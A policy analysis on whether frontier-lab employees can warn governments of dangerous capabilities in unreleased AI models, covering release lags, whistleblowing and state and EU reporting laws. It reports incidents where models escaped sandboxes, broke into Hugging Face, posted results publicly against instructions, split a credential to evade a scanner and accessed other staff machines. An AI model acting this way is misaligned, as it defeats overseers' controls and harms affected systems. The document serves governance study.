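# Frontier AI lab employees as early warning of capabilities governments cannot see

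## The claim that lab employees see dangerous capabilities first

The companies that build the most capable AI models use them internally before anyone outside can try them. Many people conclude that their employees will be the first to notice when a model can do something dangerous, and that governments should count on hearing about it from them. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. A day later, Senator Mark Kelly cited alarm among "the people inside AI companies" as a reason for new safeguards (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

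### The terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use, though the lab's staff may already be using it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) restrict the term to systems that only the developer can use. A wider sense that also covers models available to outsiders fits the problem better, because the version staff run may differ a good deal from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to launch training runs.

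A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or automating AI research, which could speed up the development of other dangerous capabilities. Some lists are longer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal for what developers should tell governments, also includes deception, long-term planning and power-seeking. These additions are harder to spot. People have to infer power-seeking from what a model did, for example, while hacking leaves a compromised computer as evidence.

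Labs look for dangerous abilities with capability evaluations, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. Employees may also discover one by chance while using the model for their own work.

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The law protects only some of these disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. Governments also get plenty of useful information without whistleblowing, such as when an engineer answers an official's questions about a model with her employer's permission.

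### Five links

Spelled out, the argument for relying on employees is a chain:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in models that only the company can use.
2. Some employees observe them there.
3. Those employees recognise what they are seeing.
4. They tell a government.
5. The government can judge the report and act on it in time.

The popular claim that lab employees see dangerous capabilities first covers only the first two links, and a government that relies on employees needs all five to hold. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. These numbers are made up, and the real odds could be higher or lower. Many people may work with the same model, and only one of them has to speak up, which improves the odds. But whatever keeps one employee quiet probably keeps her colleagues quiet too, so a hundred observers help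 much less than a hundred independent chances would.

The most advanced models exist first inside the companies building them, as Stix and colleagues put it, which is close to true by definition. Kwon and Casper explain that a product on the market produces signals whether or not its maker cooperates, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. A model in internal use produces none of these signals, so governments cannot reliably determine which systems a company is running, what they can do or what staff use them for.

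Lab employees do not necessarily notice a dangerous capability in their own models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify the harms a technology does. Employees can use a model for months without noticing an ability that someone outside the lab discovers after release.

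The source usually cited for this claim is *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government might detect AI-related threats. Its wording is more careful than the popular version, saying that researchers at the frontier are "often among the first people" to identify "certain kinds of capabilities". They were not among the first in a case from the summer of 2026. During a test, an OpenAI agent running partly on an unreleased prototype escaped its enclosure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had been unaware of the hack for roughly a week, according to a letter from ten House members described in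 FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The capability was in an internal model, which is consistent with the claim, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

Seeing a capability is different from recognizing whether it is dangerous, as the Axios report shows. Mills's sources had seen or heard about much the same models but disagreed about what those models meant. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. An official would therefore learn something quite different depending on which source they heard from.

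Wasil and colleagues describe a fictional scenario that seems believable, in which a lab's new model speeds up AI research tenfold and a few employees worry about national security. They do nothing because they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Real insiders have had the same doubt about being taken seriously. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from many industries, at least 90% of them insiders, and found that many had to overcome fear of retaliation and a lack of trust that anyone would act. Because the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, it cannot show how many insiders saw something and kept quiet, which is the number a government would most like to have.

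The same fictional scenario shows how little time a government might have to act. Within a few days to a few months of the company handing its research over to the model, nobody controls the system. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development and secure the model's weights (its learned parameters) within 48 hours of detecting the danger. Even if the scenario is unlikely, it shows that a report left for six weeks in the inbox of an agency without AI expertise would come too late for that response.

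### The Right to Warn letter

The familiar version of the claim comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. According to Time, its thirteen signatories were eleven current or former OpenAI employees, plus one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

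The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how large the risks of different kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not think every company would volunteer it.

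This claim is narrower than the one people now attach to the letter. The signatories described employees as among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public while there was no effective government oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, wrote in a post quoted by Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* that staff were "some of the only people in a position to warn the public". Neither statement is a prediction that employees will notice a new capability early, and regulators are one of several audiences in the letter. Later that year, Wasil and colleagues moved the idea closer to early warning by quoting the letter in a list of ways the federal government might detect an AI emergency.

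The letter put four requests to the companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding pay or shares a person has already earned.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
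3. Support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that employees should try it before going public.

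All four requests are about getting people to speak. That made sense at the time. Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* recounts that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group, called employees "an important line of safety defense" that would shut down if they could not speak freely. But granting all four requests would not help an employee tell a dangerous result from an impressive one, and only the provision for an independent organisation with relevant expertise addresses whether those who receive a warning can understand it.

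The response has been uneven. OpenAI answered at the time that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. xAI has since promised employees anonymous internal reporting, and protection if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates this commitment as clear but short on detail. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

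### Three uses of employees

People who call lab employees an early warning system tend to treat three different functions as one, and how much of the chain has to hold depends on the function.

The most demanding version is the tripwire for one capability. An employee sees that an unreleased model can, say, break into well-defended networks, and a government hears of it soon enough to act. Every link has to work, and quickly. In Beri and Baker's cases, at least two thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, which is prompt for corporate fraud but could be several models too late in AI. Half of them went first to someone inside their own organisation. Wasil and colleagues treat whistleblowers as one source among several, alongside regular interviews with lab researchers, government testing of models, mandatory company reports and the monitoring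 of public sources.

Lab employees could also do a looser job, which is to give officials a general sense of how fast AI is progressing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, did something like this when it paid the research organisation Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. xAI's framework provides for surveys of its staff on the capability gains they expect. Access to secret models matters less for this job, because researchers also judge the pace from public ones. They still have to observe progress and recognise its significance, but with twenty respondents, individual misjudgements partly cancel out, though a bias shared by the whole profession does not. Telling the government is much easier, because nobody has to accuse an employer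 or reveal a particular result. The government still has to interpret what it hears, but no single answer sets a deadline for it to act. The AISI project set out to explore researchers' differing predictions, so officials should expect a spread of opinion. Even that may be new to many of them. After a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning in September 2026, one policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never before heard from a researcher.

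Employees can also help governments check what companies report. The ten House members who wrote about the Hugging Face incident said that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats whistleblower protection as one support for a policy of "trust but verify". Employees can provide this check even if the capability did not appear first inside the lab. It requires an employee who has seen the relevant test or document and is willing to report it, and a government able to compare that account with the company's. This takes less judgement than early warning, because the employee needs to know only that the company's statement is false or incomplete, not how dangerous the model is. The employee's report can also come later and still be useful, at least where the misstatement concerns a continuing practice.

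Whistleblowers in other industries have played this role. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, typically for around three years, and almost all of the whistleblowers understood its general scope. The precedent carries over to AI, except that an employee may not know what her company has told the government. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to send the state confidential summaries of risk, and Kwon and Casper note that the underlying evaluation data stays with the company. An employee who knows a test result but not what was reported about it cannot know that there is anything to correct, so the official holding the summary would have to ask her.

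## How a capability can exist inside a lab before governments see it

A model's release lag is the time between its first internal use and its public release. The lag can last weeks or months, during which an employee might know of a dangerous capability that no official has heard about. The value of her warning depends on how long the lag lasts and on what outsiders could find out without her in that time.

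### From training to release

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months of computation on a huge scale. The owner of the data centre can see that something large is running, but not what the model will be able to do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts advance knowledge of a new training run among the business secrets that disclosure could reveal to a competitor.

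During training, the lab saves working copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test and use before training has finished. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A model can therefore be doing real work before there is a finished product for officials to ask about.

Labs also run capability evaluations, and the results can reach the public quickly if the lab wants them to. In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of its unreleased model Astra pointed to large gains in hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026),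 can with the right tools find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to disclose this finding. If it had kept quiet, an official would probably have had to hear about it from an employee.

Stix and colleagues expected labs to discover many of their models' abilities by putting them to work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, later described such a case. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, the model did things that the company's evaluations had not caught. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which they run, but this one often kept looking for a way out.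 In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. In another case, a scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so it split the credential in two, disguised the halves and put them back together while the program ran.

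OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. By the time of the post, the model had been back in use for "several weeks". The public learned of the failures, the pause and the return all at once, but any employee who lost access would have known weeks earlier that something was wrong. OpenAI gave no date for the pause and did not mention telling any government, though it may have done so privately.

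A lab can also let outsiders test its systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI gave unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, to AISI and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. Charnock and colleagues note that the government testers found several ways around the classifiers. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Officials learn a lot from these tests, but they depend on the lab for access, so the lab has a lot of influence over when they start and which version they get.

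According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days, but restricted its most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. A researcher who bought access that month could examine much of what Astra could do, but not the full extent of the ability that OpenAI considered critical, so the information gap about a dangerous capability can persist after a model is released.

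### Why internal use is so quiet

Release still lets users, researchers, journalists and competitors try a model for themselves, and because they owe its maker nothing, they can expose what it does. If one of them gets it to write working malware, she can publish her method and others can repeat it. Before release, nearly everyone who can try the model works for the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

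A lab can publish an unreleased model's results and still reveal very little about the model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, two organisations from the Lean community certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

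Strangers verified the result in one day, but they could not verify anything about the system that had helped produce it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that the announcement did not state which version of Claude Alpöge had used. Four days later Mills reported that it was an unreleased "research" version. It is also unclear what the proof implies about dangerous capabilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the same skill might speed up AI research, or might extend little beyond mathematics and coding. Somebody with access to the model could start to find out by giving it other work.

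The company's interests also affected the timing. Alpöge had the proof late on Sunday 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it. He published that Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect", as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) recounts. A five-day delay hardly matters for a theorem, but it could matter for a hacking capability if a lab had a similar reason to wait.

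A model used only inside a lab can still leave traces outside it if it has a route to the internet, so Kwon and Casper go a little too far when they write that internal use generates no outside signals at all. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its model had posted on GitHub, but other people working on the same benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, so a competitor's model was building on work by a model that OpenAI had not released. The break-in at Hugging Face was another trace. Such traces make poor warnings, since they appear only after the model has got past its limits, and outsiders may not understand them. People who read the GitHub entry learned a better way to train a small language model, but they had no obvious way of learning that a model had broken out of a sandbox to post it.

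A regulator might try to demand the information instead, but Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Normally a regulator first establishes that the law covers a company's activity, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Whether the law covers an internal model depends on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and what the staff use it for. The regulator needs these facts to show that the law applies, but it cannot compel the company to reveal them until it has shown that. Under one proposed federal law, the government could ask for a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if it already knew whom to ask. Kwon and Casper believe a company could ignore its duties for years, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

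This circularity is weaker in practice, because there are only a handful of well-known frontier labs and an official can ask OpenAI what it is running. She still has difficulty with models she has never heard of. New York's registration scheme does not solve this, because it identifies developers and not their internal systems. Her information also goes out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training, tools and tasks every day through February. By March it may be able to do a good deal more, though no single change was large enough for the company to report.

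### Why the internal version can do more

A lab's staff may have a more capable version of a model than the public has, even when both have the same name. Labs train public models to refuse harmful requests and surround them with filters. Stix and colleagues point out that these safeguards often reduce what a model can do, which gives a company a reason to weaken them for its own staff. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, gives the example of an image generator in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. Without safeguards, the generator can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene, and people who have seen only the restricted version will not know to distrust its pictures. Similarly, if a public model refuses to help testers with biological weapons, they learn little about what it knows.

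Internal models may also have access to more of the company's systems. Stix and colleagues had to speculate about this in April 2025, because they found no public evidence of what labs allowed their internal models to access. OpenAI's July 2026 post provides some. In one incident, which the company rated low severity, the model was looking for a missing resource. It logged into other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried and failed to get into her colleagues' machines. This kind of access, which a customer's chatbot lacks, lets a model run experiments and change code, so staff may see it do things that no customer could ask of it.

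Charnock and colleagues note that a model given more computing power while it works on a problem can perform far better than its training alone would suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI used a non-public system on another of mathematics' million-dollar problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. Very few customers would spend that much on one question, so a released model may have abilities that only its maker has seen.

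However, internal versions do not always run with fewer controls. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with Astra's release, describes stricter isolation for the company's internal work, monitoring of everything its models do there, and an evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. Such monitoring makes it more likely that someone at the company will see what a model can do, though it does not make the model less capable.

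### How long the lag lasts

Labs rarely publish the date when their staff began using a model. There may be no exact date, since a model can gradually turn from an experiment into a daily tool. The table gives the earliest internal use or testing on public record, so most of the lags are minimums. A dash means none of the works named in this section gives a date.

| Model | Earliest known internal use or testing | Earliest known government access | Public release | Release lag |
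|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 | None known; AISI and CAISI did not yet exist | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Late in its development, no exact date | – | – | Unknown |
| Long-running model (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | – | Not by 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By early August 2026 | Before release, no exact date | From 3 September 2026, in stages | At least 27 days |
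| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | – | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By 6 October 2026, perhaps by August | – | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The figure of six months between GPT-4's development and its release comes from Stix and colleagues. They also mention an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. A lag of half a year may have been normal at the time. The public can learn about a capability during the lag if the company chooses to disclose it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic did so with Mythos, publishing test results and reporting a leap in hacking ability before releasing the model.

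Astra's 27 days are counted from 7 August, when OpenAI announced the model's test results. Staff were probably using it before then, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that it was already running some of OpenAI's internal agents. Part of the delay came from OpenAI slowing the release to do more safety testing. Because a long lag can result from caution, a government would be wrong to press labs to release sooner so that it could learn more.

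OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim of September 2026 came from its mathematics model. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from the model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Torres counts 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. On 24 November Mills still described the model as unreleased.

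The date for Claude is the least certain. Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, but Anthropic had announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had improved an older result on the same problem, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If this was the same version, the lag was at least twelve weeks. Anthropic also said in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so an official who relied on that statement would have been surprised three months later.

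The proof looks secure. The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, had not decided whether to award it, and that nobody yet fully understood the argument.

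The table gives a complete lag only for GPT-4, so it cannot show whether lags are getting longer or shorter. The column on government access is nearly empty, but labs may have briefed officials or given them access in confidence.

### How much a lag hides

METR's time horizon gives a rough way to convert a lag in months into a difference in capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) both put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, an unreleased model L months ahead of the best public one can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long, or about 1.7 times for three months, 2.8 for six and 8 for a year. If the best public model could do ten-hour tasks, a model three months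 ahead could do tasks of about 17 hours.

How much progress a lag hides from governments depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. A six-month lag hides growth by a factor of 1.8 at the slower rate and about 4 at the faster one.

These figures are only indicative. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026, so nobody can check whether the real factor for the most capable models is 1.7 or 5. The formula also assumes that public and internal models sit on the same smooth curve and get similar resources, which fails when a lab puts 10,000 AI systems on one problem. Dangerous capabilities also need not grow smoothly. A model that handles tasks 1.7 times as long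 may be a slightly better programmer, or it may be the first that can get through a well-defended network on its own.

### Whether short lags make the gap harmless

If the lag is only a month or two, governments may lose little by waiting for the release. Criminals and careless customers cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and METR agrees that testing before public release prevents many such harms. A short lag also limits how much warning an employee can give. If she reports a capability four weeks before the release, officials learn of it at most four weeks earlier than they would from the news, though she may also tell them things the company leaves out.

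METR argues that a model can do serious harm before anyone releases it. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, since they may have access to it without the usual restrictions. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. A company can take a model off the market or tell its staff to stop using it, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as they exist. METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they do not know about.

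When METR published this in January 2025, it was mostly an argument about what could happen. OpenAI's disclosures from the summer of 2026 are evidence for the part about unintended goals, but not for the parts about theft or misuse by employees. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Waiting for that model's release would not have revealed what it could do.

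The labs now largely accept METR's point. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The case for waiting also depends on a release coming. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mills reports that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use.

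Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that something similar would happen for commercial reasons. A lab may gain more from using a model that can do its researchers' work than from selling it, and keeping the model in-house also denies it to competitors. Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a superintelligence, so anything it builds before then will probably stay inside the company.

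The formula has no value of L for a model that is never released. If a lab stopped releasing models and the time horizon of its internal ones kept doubling every four months, that horizon would be eight times as long as its last public model's after one year and 64 times as long after two. No outside user would ever test the internal models, so officials would have to rely on the company's reports, any outside testers it let in, and its employees.

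## What companies tell governments about unreleased models

An employee's warning matters most where the official channels leave something out. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that require frontier labs to report something about the models their staff use, and some labs also accept voluntary testing and review. None of these laws clearly requires a lab to tell an official at the time that an unreleased model has passed a test for a dangerous capability.

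### Who has to report, and about what

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. All three cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Kwon and Casper, and Charnock and colleagues, describe the European rules.

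| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Incident reports due | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Routine reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | The same as New York | Safety framework, and a detailed report if the model counts as on the market |
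| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; the Attorney General also gets incident reports | EU AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | A new state centre helps review safety frameworks | Annual independent audit | Regulators can request more documents |

Only large developers have to submit the quarterly summaries. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This is an odd test for unreleased models, because a company can build one without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so its revenue would presumably be below the threshold. It could train a very capable model without having to send any state a summary, though it would still have to report incidents.

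The summaries also cover only "catastrophic risk". All three laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

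This definition leaves out some of what people usually mean by a dangerous capability. A model that makes a skilled criminal hacker ten times faster could do enormous damage, but it may not meet the definition if a person directs each attack. Automating AI research is not on the list, so a company would have to report on it only if the company foresaw one of the listed outcomes. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add disclosures about AI systems that build AI.

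### Why a test result is not an incident

Legislators did have new capabilities in mind. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has nearly the same sentence. But the definition of a critical safety incident, again the same in all three states, is much narrower. It has four parts:

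1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

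A model can pass every hacking test a lab has without meeting any of these conditions. If thieves copied an unreleased model's weights but nobody was harmed, the lab would not have to file an incident report.

The events of summer 2026 could have fallen outside the definition. Nobody is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the break-in would count only under the fourth part, and only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI. The long-running model that disguised a credential to get it past a scanner fits better, because it was evading its developer's controls. OpenAI could still have judged that the episode did not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the state would have had no report with which to dispute that judgment.

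The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, so a lab that spends three weeks investigating might argue that it discovered the incident only at the end. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a lab faces no deadline while it is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was of the Hugging Face hack for roughly a week. All three laws require a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

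A company's incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Members of the public can also file reports, and a lab employee could presumably use the same form. The state offices must review companies' reports but only "may" review public ones. The form also includes a question about why the event counts as a critical safety incident, which an employee who has seen an alarming test result but no incident would struggle to answer.

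### The quarterly summaries

Unreleased models are more likely to come up in the quarterly summaries. A large developer has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what the company should disclose about internal use. Kwon and Casper add that the company does not have to include its test data, methods or raw incident logs. A two-page summary might well comply if it stated only that a model raised concerns about hacking and that the company considers its safeguards adequate.

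A company cannot avoid making assessments, because each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering how they set and test thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also follow that framework, though in Illinois only from 2028. This gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a lab's framework says it will notify CAISI when a model passes a hacking threshold, failing to do so would break state law. However, the company chooses both the threshold and the promise. Kwon and Casper also note that the laws require a review before "extensive" internal use but don't define "extensive".

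California also lets the company choose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable. New York is stricter, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

The people best able to understand a summary may never see it. Each state must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. New York may pass them to other government bodies, which could include CAISI. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. California's clause also allows the state to send the federal government reports from employees its law protects. California could therefore have clearer legal authority to share an employee's account of a dangerous model with the federal government than to share the company's own summary.

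*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help if one state had experts and another had the relevant report, but it would not add anything to the reports. The states' reporting sections also require officials to review incident reports but not the quarterly summaries.

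### When European rules reach internal models

The EU's AI Act covers unreleased models less directly. Companies can comply with its duties on the most capable general-purpose models by following its Code of Practice, which calls for a detailed report on each model. The report must include evaluation results and describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. It is due when the company places the model on the market, which a lab that keeps its model in-house may never do.

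Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers most internal models. They cite Recital 97, an explanatory passage, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Labs generally do this when they connect a model to their own tools and code. Yet they also say that for internal-only systems, European regulators will mainly see the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Recital 97 makes an internal model count as marketed, the company should have to submit the detailed report as well. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that nobody has tested the key boundaries. Their argument also concerns systems that a company deploys in the EU, so it may not apply to a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

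Where the European rules do apply, they account better for changes in a model. A company must update its report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it can use new tools or more computing power. The company decides what counts as material, so gradual improvements may still go unreported. The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, at any stage of a model's life. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit that description more easily than any part of the American definition.

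### Who checks the reports

All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Enforcing this depends on someone finding out that a statement was false. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the California and New York laws. The risk of being contradicted by an employee probably helps keep a company honest in its summaries.

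New York has since added some capacity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the state opened its portal for developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, National Law Review reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. This could give New York the expertise to question a summary, but the centre would need access to test an unreleased model, and the law's reporting section does not provide it.

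Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of any large developer's annual revenue, so damage to a company's reputation may deter it more.

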